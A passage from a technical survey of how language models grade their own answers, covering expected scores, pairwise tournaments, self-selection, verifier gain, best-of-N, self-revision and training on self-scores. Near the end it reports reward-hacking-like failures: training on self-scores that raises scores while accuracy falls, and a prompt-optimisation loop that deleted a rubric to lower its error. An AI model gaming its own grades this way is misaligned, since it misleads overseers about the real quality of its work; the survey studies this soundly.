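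Consistent answers were still more reliable, with an error rate of 5.8% compared with 34% for the rest. But about 90% of all answers were consistent, so they included most of the errors. The two models also shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Adding a second model therefore removes fewer mistakes than one might hope, and the method is then no longer self-scoring.

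### Using the probabilities behind a score

When a model writes "8", it has also assigned a probability to every other score it could have written. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text, uses these probabilities to calculate an expected score:

expected score = Σ *p*(*v*) × *v*

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of score *v*. The table shows two answers that would both most likely get an 8.

| Answer | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Expected score |
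|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.2 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7.7 |

The expected score breaks the tie. It equals the average of the final numbers the model would produce if sampled very many times, but takes only one call. This removes the randomness in that last step and most of the effect of rounding, but not any systematic error. If the model writes an analysis before the score, the probabilities also depend on that particular analysis, so repeating the whole process can still help. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

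A grader can combine pairwise comparison with rubrics and repeated scoring. The one described in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) takes two answers at a time and calculates an expected score for each on several criteria. It averages each answer's scores over the criteria and over repeated evaluations, then converts the two averages into a probability that one answer is better than the other.

### Comparing two answers

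A model that would give two answers 10 out of 10 can still rank one above the other, because a comparison has no maximum score. The judge's severity also stops mattering, since an error that raises both answers equally doesn't change which one wins. Comparison doesn't remove errors that favour one answer, so a model that misses the mistake in a wrong answer may still prefer it. The judge may also favour an answer because it came first or second. Asking in both orders reveals this bias but requires twice as many comparisons.

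Ties can also return if the judge may decline to choose. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the model compares solutions on separate aspects, such as logical soundness or common mistakes, and may reply that it has no preference. The choice of aspects matters, as it does in a rubric. One prompt asks which solution is more difficult and sophisticated, which could favour a complicated wrong solution over a simple right one.

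Comparing every pair is practical for a few answers. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which applies the method to an AI agent's possible next actions, needs only six comparisons for four candidates. Sixteen candidates would need 120. A single-elimination tournament, the default in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, reduces that to 15, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. If a judge prefers the only right answer to a wrong one 80% of the time, that answer has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving all four rounds. As a compromise, the grader in *LLM-as-an-Improver* compares each answer with its neighbours in a random ring, then with a few answers that did well.

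### How LLaMA-Berry ranks answers

For *LLaMA-Berry*, the successor to MCTSr, Zhang and colleagues trained a small comparison model, Gemma 2 2B, on about 7.8 million pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. Human ratings of individual steps determined the better solution in some pairs, and the final result determined it in others. The model reads a question and two solutions and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether the first is better. Preference training made the correct reply more likely, and the probability of "Yes" is used as the probability that the first solution is better.

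The system turns these choices into a ranking in four steps:

1. It records a win for the first solution if its probability of winning is at least 0.5.
2. It adds implied wins. If A beats B and B beats C, then A also counts as beating C.
3. It ranks solutions by how many others they beat (a Borda count) and settles ties by direct comparison.
4. It converts each rank into a score, 1 − (rank − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of solutions.

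Four solutions therefore get scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The search adds 0.9 times a solution's score to 0.1 times the share of that solution's own rewrites that it beats.

The scores can't bunch at the top, because only one solution can be first. But they don't show whether any solution is good. If all four are wrong, the least bad one still gets 1, so these scores would be useless for a pass mark or for deciding when to stop revising.

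The second step can also spread an error. Suppose the true order of four solutions is A, B, C, D, and the model gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A. Counting only direct wins, A and B have two each and C and D have one each, so the two best solutions still lead. Counting implied wins, D also beats B and C because it beat A. The wins now form a cycle in which every solution beats every other, so all four tie. The direct comparisons that should settle the tie contain the same cycle.

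Zhang and colleagues report large gains over self-scoring when LLaMA-3.1 8B writes the solutions. On GSM8K, the full system solved 95.0% of the problems with eight rollouts and 96.1% with sixteen, compared with 81% to 82% for the self-scored search. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it solved five and eight, respectively, compared with two. The judge compared answers instead of scoring them, but it was also a different model, trained on millions of labelled pairs, so these results don't establish that comparing answers improves a model's judgment. Testing the format alone would require one model without that training to judge the same answers both ways.

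The gains may also be smaller than they look. On GPQA Diamond, LLaMA-3.1 8B got 30.4% of the questions right in one attempt, and a majority vote over eight answers from the search got 39.4%. When the trained model chose among sixteen answers, the reported score was 92.4%, compared with 78.0% for OpenAI's much stronger o1. A small model trained on mathematics seems unlikely to recognise right answers in graduate-level science so reliably. The 92.4% looks more like coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the sixteen answers is right. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time.

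If so, the full system's GSM8K figures may also be coverage, since they match the figures for the trained model's supposed choices. Comparing them with the self-scored figures would then be unfair unless those were coverage too. That seems unlikely, because the self-scored figures didn't rise with more rollouts.

Majority votes avoid this problem. With the older LLaMA-3 8B, a vote over eight answers from the search solved 86.4% of GSM8K, while a vote over eight independent answers solved 78.4%. On 500 problems from MATH, the figures were 35.2% and 30.0%. These gains are easier to believe, although the search used more computation and its rewriting may account for some of the difference.

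### Relying less on uncertain scores

Other search methods keep the untrained self-score but change how much it counts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELT*, pull each answer's score towards the average for the whole tree:

adjusted score = (*C* × tree average + sum of the answer's scores) / (*C* + number of scores)

They set *C* to 2, which is like starting each answer with two extra scores equal to the tree average. If that average is 60, an answer with a single score of 90 gets (120 + 90)/3 = 70. An answer with eight scores averaging 80 gets (120 + 640)/10 = 76 and ranks higher. The adjustment reduces the advantage of a lucky first score. It can't change the order of answers with the same number of scores, and it doesn't correct an error that the model repeats.

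Wu and colleagues tested this change separately, using LLaMA-3.1 8B, 100-step searches and about 100 multiple-choice questions per subject. One version of the search built answers sentence by sentence, and the other rewrote whole answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Subject | One attempt, step by step | Sentences, plain average | Sentences, adjusted | Whole answers, plain average | Whole answers, adjusted |
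|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 49.0 | 39.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| College physics | 71.6 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 72.5 | 78.4 |
| College chemistry | 61.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

With so few questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the 14- and 13-point gains in algebra are more convincing. They also show how poorly the plain self-scores had guided the search. The sentence-by-sentence version with plain averages did no better than one ordinary attempt in any subject. In algebra, the right answer was among the tree's few representative answers for 85% of the questions, but the search returned it for only 39%. Some of that 85% must be luck, because several different answers to a multiple-choice question will often include the right one.

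In *MASTER* (2025), Gan, Zhao and colleagues ask the model how confident it is in each score and use its reply as a weight:

value = *c* × first score + (1 − *c*) × average of later scores

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and the later scores come from finished attempts further along the branch that the model judged to have failed. If the first score is 0.9 and the later ones average 0.1, a confidence of 0.3 gives a value of 0.34, while a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.82. The formula therefore corrects a bad score only if the model stated low confidence in it.

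Gan and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and tested each version with GPT-4 on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require information from several passages, WebShop simulates online shopping, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Version | HotpotQA | WebShop | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
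| Full method | 76.0 | 80.0 | 91.0 |
| First score only | 72.3 | 70.3 | 91.0 |
| Weighted value, no bonus for rarely visited branches | 73.7 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| Weighted value, bonus not scaled by confidence | 70.0 | 67.7 | 91.0 |
| No fact check before scoring | 62.3 | 56.3 | 86.3 |
| Random first scores | 23.3 | 15.7 | 74.3 |

The weighted value added 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on WebShop compared with using the first score alone. But it also used the later scores, and no version combined the first and later scores with a fixed weight, so the benefit of stated confidence remains unclear. The comparison of bonuses is also inconclusive. At a confidence of 0.9, the unscaled bonus is about 13 times as large as the scaled one, so it may have done poorly only because it was too large. On MBPP the formula made no difference, probably because the model could see the results of real tests and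 was confident in its scores.

Random scores did far worse than GPT-4's own, which is good evidence that its self-scores contained useful information. The fact check, in which the model comments on the accuracy of its work before scoring it, also mattered more than any change to the formula. The search passes those comments on to the next steps, so they may have improved the work as well as the scores.

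A model's stated confidence is a kind of self-score, but there is little evidence that it predicts correctness. Ding tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions and compared its stated confidence with the agreement between its repeated answers. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement, but the sample was too small to show which was better, or whether stated confidence was informative at all.

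## Using self-scores to pick the best answer

When a model writes several answers and then picks one, its choice usually beats a random pick, but it often misses a correct answer among them. In a recent test on competition mathematics, two models achieved 36% and 43% of the gain that perfect choices would have given. Letting another model choose can help if that model is strong enough, but can otherwise make the results worse. In tree search, self-scores may guide every round, but in experiments that isolate their effect, they add only a little once the search has another signal to follow.

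### How much of the gain a model recovers

Suppose a model answers each question *k* times. A random pick from the *k* answers would be right as often as the average answer is. A perfect pick would be right whenever at least one of the *k* answers is, which is the coverage. The room for improvement is the distance between the two, and the recovered share is the part of it that the model's own choice wins back:

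recovered share = (accuracy of the model's choice − average accuracy) / (coverage − average accuracy)

The share is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. A model that chooses worse than chance has a negative share.

In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain had two models answer each of 86 AIME problems eight times and then choose among their own answers. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, with the numbers of problems and the average accuracy calculated from Jain's percentages.

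| GPT-5.4-mini | Share of problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| An average answer is right (derived) | 34.7% | about 30 |
| The model's own choice is right | 41.9% | 36 |
| At least one of eight answers is right | 54.7% | 47 |

The room for improvement was about 20 points and the model won back 7.2 of them, which is 36%. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%.

The result would look much better without the comparison to random choice. GPT-5.4-mini chose correctly on 36 of the 47 problems where at least one of the eight answers was right, or 77%. But a random pick would have been right on about 63% of those problems, because on many of them most of the eight answers were right.

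AIME suits this kind of measurement because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it exactly and lucky guesses don't inflate coverage as they do on a multiple-choice exam. The recovered share depends on the number of attempts, *k*, so comparing models is fair only if they had the same *k*.

The model picked a wrong answer when a right one was available on 11 of 86 problems (12.8%), but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%. Jain also reports that the gap widens with ability, since the stronger of the two models left more points unclaimed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the number of unclaimed points is a poor measure of judgment because it also depends on how many points better selection could add. If two models each recover 40% of the points available, one with 20 available leaves 12 unclaimed and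 one with 40 leaves 24, even though they judge their answers equally well.

Majority voting had beaten self-scored search on the easier questions of GSM8K, but it didn't solve the problem. Jain links the failure to how varied the answers were. On hard problems, the right answer may turn up only once or twice in eight attempts.

Both of Jain's models are smaller, cheaper versions in their families. A limited search found no published recovered share for the largest models of late 2026, so it isn't clear whether they are any better at choosing answers.

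### Testing whether checking is easier

If checking an answer were much easier than producing one, a model should recover most of the gain available from picking its best answer. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* says the belief that checking is easier comes from computational complexity theory. It argues that this theory is irrelevant to language models to the extent that they work by approximate retrieval, reproducing something close to what they have seen instead of calculating an answer.

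*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the generation–verification gap, which is the improvement in a model's accuracy when it filters its own answers and keeps the ones it judges best. A positive gap means that the model uses knowledge in checking its answers that it didn't fully use in writing them. According to a summary by Lu, Teehan and colleagues in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), the gap grew with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, and models could improve their answers to Sudoku puzzles this way but not their recall of facts. The models were early ones without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length.

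*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) later used the same name for coverage minus the accuracy of the chosen answers, so a larger gap is worse there, whereas it is better under the earlier definition. In Jain's test, GPT-5.4-mini's choice beat the average answer by about 7 points, which corresponds to the earlier definition, and fell short of coverage by about 13 points, which corresponds to the later one.

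Lu and colleagues use a measure close to the first meaning. They imagine a system that keeps sampling answers until the judge accepts one. In the long run, the accuracy of such a system equals the share of accepted answers that are right, so they define

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − average accuracy

In terms of TPR and FPR, this is

verifier gain = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (TPR − FPR) / pass rate

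For a model that is right 60% of the time, a lenient judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.65 gives a gain of 8.7 points. The gain shrinks when the model makes fewer mistakes for the judge to filter out. With the same judge, a model that is right 95% of the time gains only 1.5 points.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They also ran the sampling procedure itself for 144 pairs of answering and judging models, with up to ten attempts per question. The formula predicted the real improvement better as the number of attempts grew. Models gained least when they judged their own answers, and more accurate models did not gain more. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families improved somewhat by checking their own answers, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained to reason at length, barely improved.

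Lu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. These phrases don't prove that the models really checked their work, and part of the result probably arises because the formula leaves less room for gain as accuracy rises. But more accurate models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, which the lack of room can't explain. That would make sense if the models had already caught the errors they could detect, leaving only those they couldn't.

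Gains also depended on the type of task, and were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on general knowledge, science and common sense. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, even if they couldn't have filled it in. But checking the claim that a certain enzyme acts in the liver requires the same knowledge as giving the right answer in the first place.

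Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, tested two models on questions that needed no outside knowledge. The models answered questions about a passage, then judged their own answers with the passage still available. They were more accurate at answering than at judging on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. When judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than when answering, and they barely attended to the answer itself. This could explain the poor verdicts, although attention is an indirect measure of what information a model uses.

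A judge that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the answers are. So if judging accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, the models would have been more accurate on those three benchmarks had they approved every answer without reading it. Yet a judge that is less accurate than the answers can still be useful for choosing among them. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts 88% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Only 85% of its verdicts are correct, but 95% of the answers it accepts are right. TPR − FPR, or the recovered share, is therefore a better test of whether self-selection works than comparing the two accuracies.

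Small models differ widely in how well they verify their own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared asking a model to verify its answer with using the average log-probability the model had given to the answer's words, which takes no extra computation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, verification was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones for Phi-2 and two Qwen models. Another model, about the same size as the larger Qwen, was poor at verifying its own answers. For the three successful models, rewording the prompt changed the AUROC (the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one) by less than 0.01.

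*Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* describes a test in which eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose between two of their own solutions and stated how confident they were. The models that separated right from wrong solutions more confidently also stated their confidence less accurately. This resembles the distinction between discrimination and severity. Part of the pattern may come from the measure, which gives higher scores to confident choices, so overconfidence can raise a model's score.

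### Letting another model choose

A judge from another model family may not share the writer's blind spots. Lu and colleagues found that gains from verification were largest when the judge and the writer came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model verified its own answers. Across families, judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models tended to write similar solutions. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a judge that "thinks differently" from the writer, and advise against using strong reasoning models to verify themselves.

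Comparing how well a model judges itself with how well it judges other families is complicated by differences in the answers being judged. When a strong model judges other families, it mostly judges weaker models, whose answers leave more room for improvement and whose mistakes are probably easier to spot. When it judges itself, the wrong answers come from questions that were hard for it, a complication that Roytburg and colleagues also found in studies of self-preference. Similarity between models' solutions can also be misleading, since two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right. A developer usually needs to know which judge is best for a particular writer, and an average over many writers of different strengths doesn't show this directly.

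Jain found that a stronger judge from another family beat self-selection by 3.5 points, while a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. On 86 problems, those are net differences of three problems and two. Even if the stronger judge's picks and the model's own had led to different results on only three problems, all three would favor the same side by chance a quarter of the time. It is plausible that a stronger judge picks better answers than the model itself and a weaker one picks worse, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

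*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) offers better evidence that a difference between models isn't enough. It adds a second model's verdict to a vote among several answers from one model. The extra verdict can change the result only when the vote is close, as it was on 59 of 570 mathematics problems. On those 59, the second model raised accuracy by 24.2 points, while another answer from the original model added nothing. Across all 570 problems, the gain is about 2.5 points.

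When the two models swapped roles, the extra verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points on the 51 close votes out of 380. The models were just as different as before, so difference alone can't explain the original gain. In a small programming test, a judge whose overall accuracy was within a point of the voting model's lowered accuracy by 24.5 points, though on only 14 close votes. In another test, a judge that was 30.5 points more accurate than the voting model raised accuracy by 17.5 points. The experimenters chose some of these combinations after seeing earlier results, so the figures are better evidence that an outside judge can do harm than of how often it does.

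A judge that is as accurate overall as the model whose answers it scores can still make the results worse, because overall accuracy includes easy questions on which the judge's verdict changes nothing. The judge needs to be right on questions where that model's answers differ, and developers can only check this by testing the judge on those questions.

### Why a longer search finds overrated answers

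With more attempts, a model is more likely to write a right answer, but also more likely to write a wrong one that it scores too highly. Because the program keeps the highest-scoring answer, it selects for these overrated wrong answers.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the model scores them 8 out of 10. Another 69% are obviously wrong and get 5. The last 1% are wrong but convincing, and get 9. The model is a very good judge on average, since it ranks a right answer above a wrong one almost 99% of the time. The table shows how often best-of-N selection would return a right answer.

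| Answers sampled | At least one is right | The highest-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 8 | 94% | 87% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 85% |
| 64 | 100% | 53% |
| 256 | 100% | 8% |

Selection works well with up to about ten answers. As more are added, it becomes increasingly likely that at least one wrong answer will be convincing enough to be chosen. Accuracy then falls sharply, even though the judge is the same and the set almost always contains a correct answer.

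Capping scores at 8 would help a great deal here. The right answers and the convincing wrong ones would tie, and a random choice among the tied answers would be right 97% of the time. Repeated scoring would not help, nor would a prompt that lowered every score equally. The cap works only because the highest scores in this example are less trustworthy than those just below them.

Tree search can do worse than independent sampling because it focuses on rewriting high-scoring answers, and a rewrite of an overrated answer may well keep the error that led to the high score. Convincing errors then make up more than their original 1% of the candidates.

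The tournaments in *Mind the Gap* show a milder version of the effect. In each round, the model compared its own answers and eliminated some. Accuracy tended to improve less with each further round, which the paper attributes to the surviving answers being more likely to have won because of the judge's errors. The gains may also shrink because later rounds have fewer wrong answers left to remove.

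In their 2026 survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues cite cases in which accuracy fell as the search got longer. They say that search helps most when a reliable check, such as a numerical checker or unit tests, can be run on the final result, and they report typical gains of 10–40% over a single attempt in those settings. When the scores track correctness only weakly, or the problem is short and easy, they suggest methods that use less computation, such as ranking a few finished answers or taking a majority vote among them.

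### What self-scores add to tree search

The MCTSr team ran no ablations, so its results don't show what the self-scores contributed. Three other experiments tested self-evaluation alongside other rewards, all with models from 2024 or earlier.

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to decide whether programs are correct. The system splits the question into smaller checks and searches over combinations of them. It needs a reward to judge which lines of reasoning are reliable, and the paper compares three. Self-consistency rewards a verdict for agreeing with the majority. In self-evaluation, the model looks for errors in its own reasoning. In simulated execution, GPT-4o writes test cases, the judging model then works through the program line by line for each test input, and a verdict earns a reward if it matches the outcome. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-Coder-V2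 16B on 100 competition-level tasks.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One direct verdict, no search | 41% |
| Majority vote over the smaller checks, no search | 54% |
| Search with self-consistency | 65% |
| Search with self-evaluation | 65% |
| Search with simulated execution | 78% |
| The same, with the model also advising which check to do next | 80% |

Self-evaluation did no better than counting agreement. The search's 11-point lead over the plain vote may not come from the reward, since the team didn't try random rewards. Simulated execution did much better, but it relied partly on a stronger model, which wrote the tests. The tests weren't enough on their own, since only 55% of GPT-4o's verdicts were correct when it used test cases to judge the programs without a search. Tracing a program step by step seems to give a model more evidence than asking whether its reasoning looks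 right.

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) started from random rewards in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*. They used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the model must stack blocks in a given arrangement. They added components to the search one at a time and measured accuracy on a group of difficult six-step puzzles.

| Search | Puzzles solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
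| Random rewards | 55.92% | – |
| + comparison with a smaller model's probabilities | 62.50% | +6.58 |
| + the model's own log-probability for each move | 67.76% | +5.26 |
| + self-evaluation | 70.39% | +2.63 |
| + putting the rewards on a common scale | 73.68% | +3.29 |
| + a better constant for the exploration bonus | 78.95% | +5.27 |
| + a different way of passing values up the tree | 80.92% | +1.97 |

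For self-evaluation, the program asked the model whether its move was correct or good and turned the probabilities behind the reply into a reward. This added the least of the three rewards. The percentages fit a set of 152 puzzles, and self-evaluation would then account for four of them. It might have added more if it had come first, because the model's log-probabilities may already contain much of the same information. Tuning the exploration constant, which involves no judgment by the model, helped twice as much.

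Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that search itself helped more than the rewards did, although they conclude that the performance of such a search depends almost entirely on its rewards. On the same puzzles, the model solved 34% with step-by-step reasoning and no search. Searching with random rewards added about 22 points, and using all three rewards together added another 14. Blocksworld is a favourable case, since fixed rules determine where the blocks are after every move and the model can't lose track of them. In *MASTER*, by contrast, random first scores did far worse than the model's own.

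In the remaining experiment, the search had access to the right answer. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) added two rewards together. The first was 1 for a finished solution with the right answer, −1 for a finished solution with a wrong answer and 0 for an unfinished solution. The second was the probability the model assigned to "correct" when asked whether the solution was heading in the right direction. The table shows the percentage of questions for which Mistral 7B found the right answer, before any training on the results of the search.

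| Benchmark | One attempt | Search with the answer key | Search with the answer key and self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 60.6 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| AI2Science (middle school) | 70.9 | 87.3 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.4 | 85.8 |

The search with the answer key gained between 8.5 and 21.9 points over a single attempt, and self-evaluation added another 0.5 to 3.2. After the team trained the model on preferences from its own searches, self-evaluation added 1.1 or 1.2 points on each benchmark. These small but consistent gains from self-evaluation suggest that it can steer a search a little faster towards the right answer when there is an answer key to identify it.

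Even these gains may overstate what a model can do alone, because the self-evaluation prompt also contained a reference answer. Xie and colleagues, who describe the reference answer as crucial, also tested the prompt without it. The chance that the model scored a right solution above a wrong one fell from 74.7% to 62.0% on GSM8K and from 65.2% to 55.8% on ARC-Challenge. On the competition problems of MATH, it fell from 76.6% to 48.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

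## Revising answers and training models on self-scores

Unlike choosing among finished answers, revision and training change what the model writes to raise its own grade, so any mistake in the grading can lead to answers that score higher without being better. Revision without outside information helps mostly on tasks where the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. Training on self-scores can match training on correct answers for a while, but in several experiments accuracy then collapsed while the scores kept rising.

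### How scores can rise while accuracy falls

In the earlier best-of-N example, 30% of answers are right and score 8, 69% are obviously wrong and score 5, and 1% are wrong but convincing and score 9. Suppose a developer trains the model on these scores, and each round of training doubles an answer's probability relative to that of an answer scoring one point lower.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Convincing wrong answers | Average self-score |
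|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 5.9 |
| 1 | 74% | 5% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 86% | 11% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 79% | 21% | 8.2 |
| 5 | 48% | 52% | 8.5 |
| 8 | 10% | 90% | 8.9 |

The first two rounds improve the answers, mostly by removing obviously wrong ones. After that, almost the only way to raise the score is to replace right answers with convincing wrong ones. The score rises in every round, so it doesn't show when the answers start getting worse.

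A stricter grader wouldn't necessarily help. Subtracting two points from every score would leave both columns of percentages unchanged, because training depends on the differences between scores.

A loop that rewrites an answer until the grade is high enough also selects for overrated answers, even though revision doesn't change the model's parameters. The same thing can happen when a program searches for better instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a second model that rated code from 1 to 5. A program kept the instructions that brought the ratings closest to reference ratings.

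One rewrite deleted the whole scoring rubric. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, so the program filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a flat 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been. The fault was in the program, not the judge's judgment, but the search found it because it reduced the error.

### Revision with and without the answer key

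Madaan and colleagues reported that the revision loop in *Self-Refine* gained 5 to 40 percentage points over a single attempt.

Later the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked how much of the gain in such experiments came from outside help. Some earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues had models criticize and rewrite their answers for up to two rounds, with and without this help. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

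| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | No answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the loop can check the answer key, it stops at the first right answer, so revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even random guessing would score well under this rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, two guesses among the remaining four would succeed half the time. That would bring GPT-3.5 to 88% and GPT-4 to 91%, which is better than GPT-4 actually did.

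Every model lost accuracy when it revised its answers without the answer key. GPT-3.5 did badly on CommonSenseQA partly because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another option. The wording of the request affected the size of the loss, but no wording was consistently best. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one request to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% after one request to verify the answer. On CommonSenseQA, the request to verify lowered accuracy more than the request to report problems.

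Huang and colleagues also re-examined a constrained-writing task from *Self-Refine*, on which revision had raised the score from 44 to 67. The comments contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to it, a single attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

### Why good models have more to lose

These results come from models of 2023. The picture for newer models is more mixed, and a formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains part of the variation. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

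change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

Revision therefore helps only if

recovery rate / harm rate > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

To gain accuracy by revising its answers, a model that is right 60% of the time needs a recovery rate (the share of wrong answers it fixes) more than 1.5 times its harm rate (the share of right answers it spoils). At 95% accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5% on GSM8K, with 1,220 right answers and 99 wrong ones. It fixed 27% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of the right ones, but ended with four fewer right answers because it had so many more to spoil than to fix.

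Zhang compared first and revised answers from 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. But it solved 76.6% of GSM8K in a single attempt in the *LLaMA-Berry* experiments, so its first answers in Zhang's tests were unusually poor. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, and some runs had tight length limits, so revision may mostly have repaired problems that a better first prompt would have avoided.

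The wording of the prompt also matters when models revise their answers. Zhang tested five revision prompts on the same first answers from 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least. When prompts pressed harder for a change, the number of right answers made wrong rose by more than the number of wrong answers corrected. Telling a model to assume its work is flawed is therefore risky when most of the work is sound.

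Revising only some answers could avoid part of the loss in accuracy. Zhang trained a small classifier to predict, from the first answer alone, whether revision would help. With Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But with Qwen3-Coder 30B on causal reasoning, the classifier rejected revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because some test questions may also have been used to tune the classifier.

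### Tasks where revision works

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with five more recent models. The gains were largest on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Checking a solution only requires reading each clause in turn, even though finding one can be very hard. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%.

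The next table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where a model has no such check. The harm and recovery rates are calculated from the shares that Stav and colleagues report.

| Model | SAT: harm | SAT: recovery | HLE: harm | HLE: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
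| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

On HLE, four of the five models turned more than half of their right answers into wrong ones. They still gained between 2.5 and 7 points because they had so few right answers to lose (Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 11%). This looks much more like answering again than finding mistakes. On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers and fixed at least half of the others, as they should if they were really checking their work.

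Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within BBEH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Two language models rated how easy each task's answers were to check, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. The researchers didn't compare revision with other uses of the extra model calls, such as a majority vote, so the experiment doesn't show that revision is the best one.

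When models revise open-ended work, the difficulty seems to be finding the faults. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 hard tasks from 11 fields, including law essays and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five turns of unguided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. But when it was told which checklist items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from about 19% to 98.4%.

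That contrast probably exaggerates how well models can fix a fault once they know about it, because Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so a missed item can reveal part of the solution. But the unguided result doesn't have this problem, and it is the one that applies to a model grading itself.

### From scores to training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on preference pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The retrained model then wrote and graded new answers to make the pairs for the next round.

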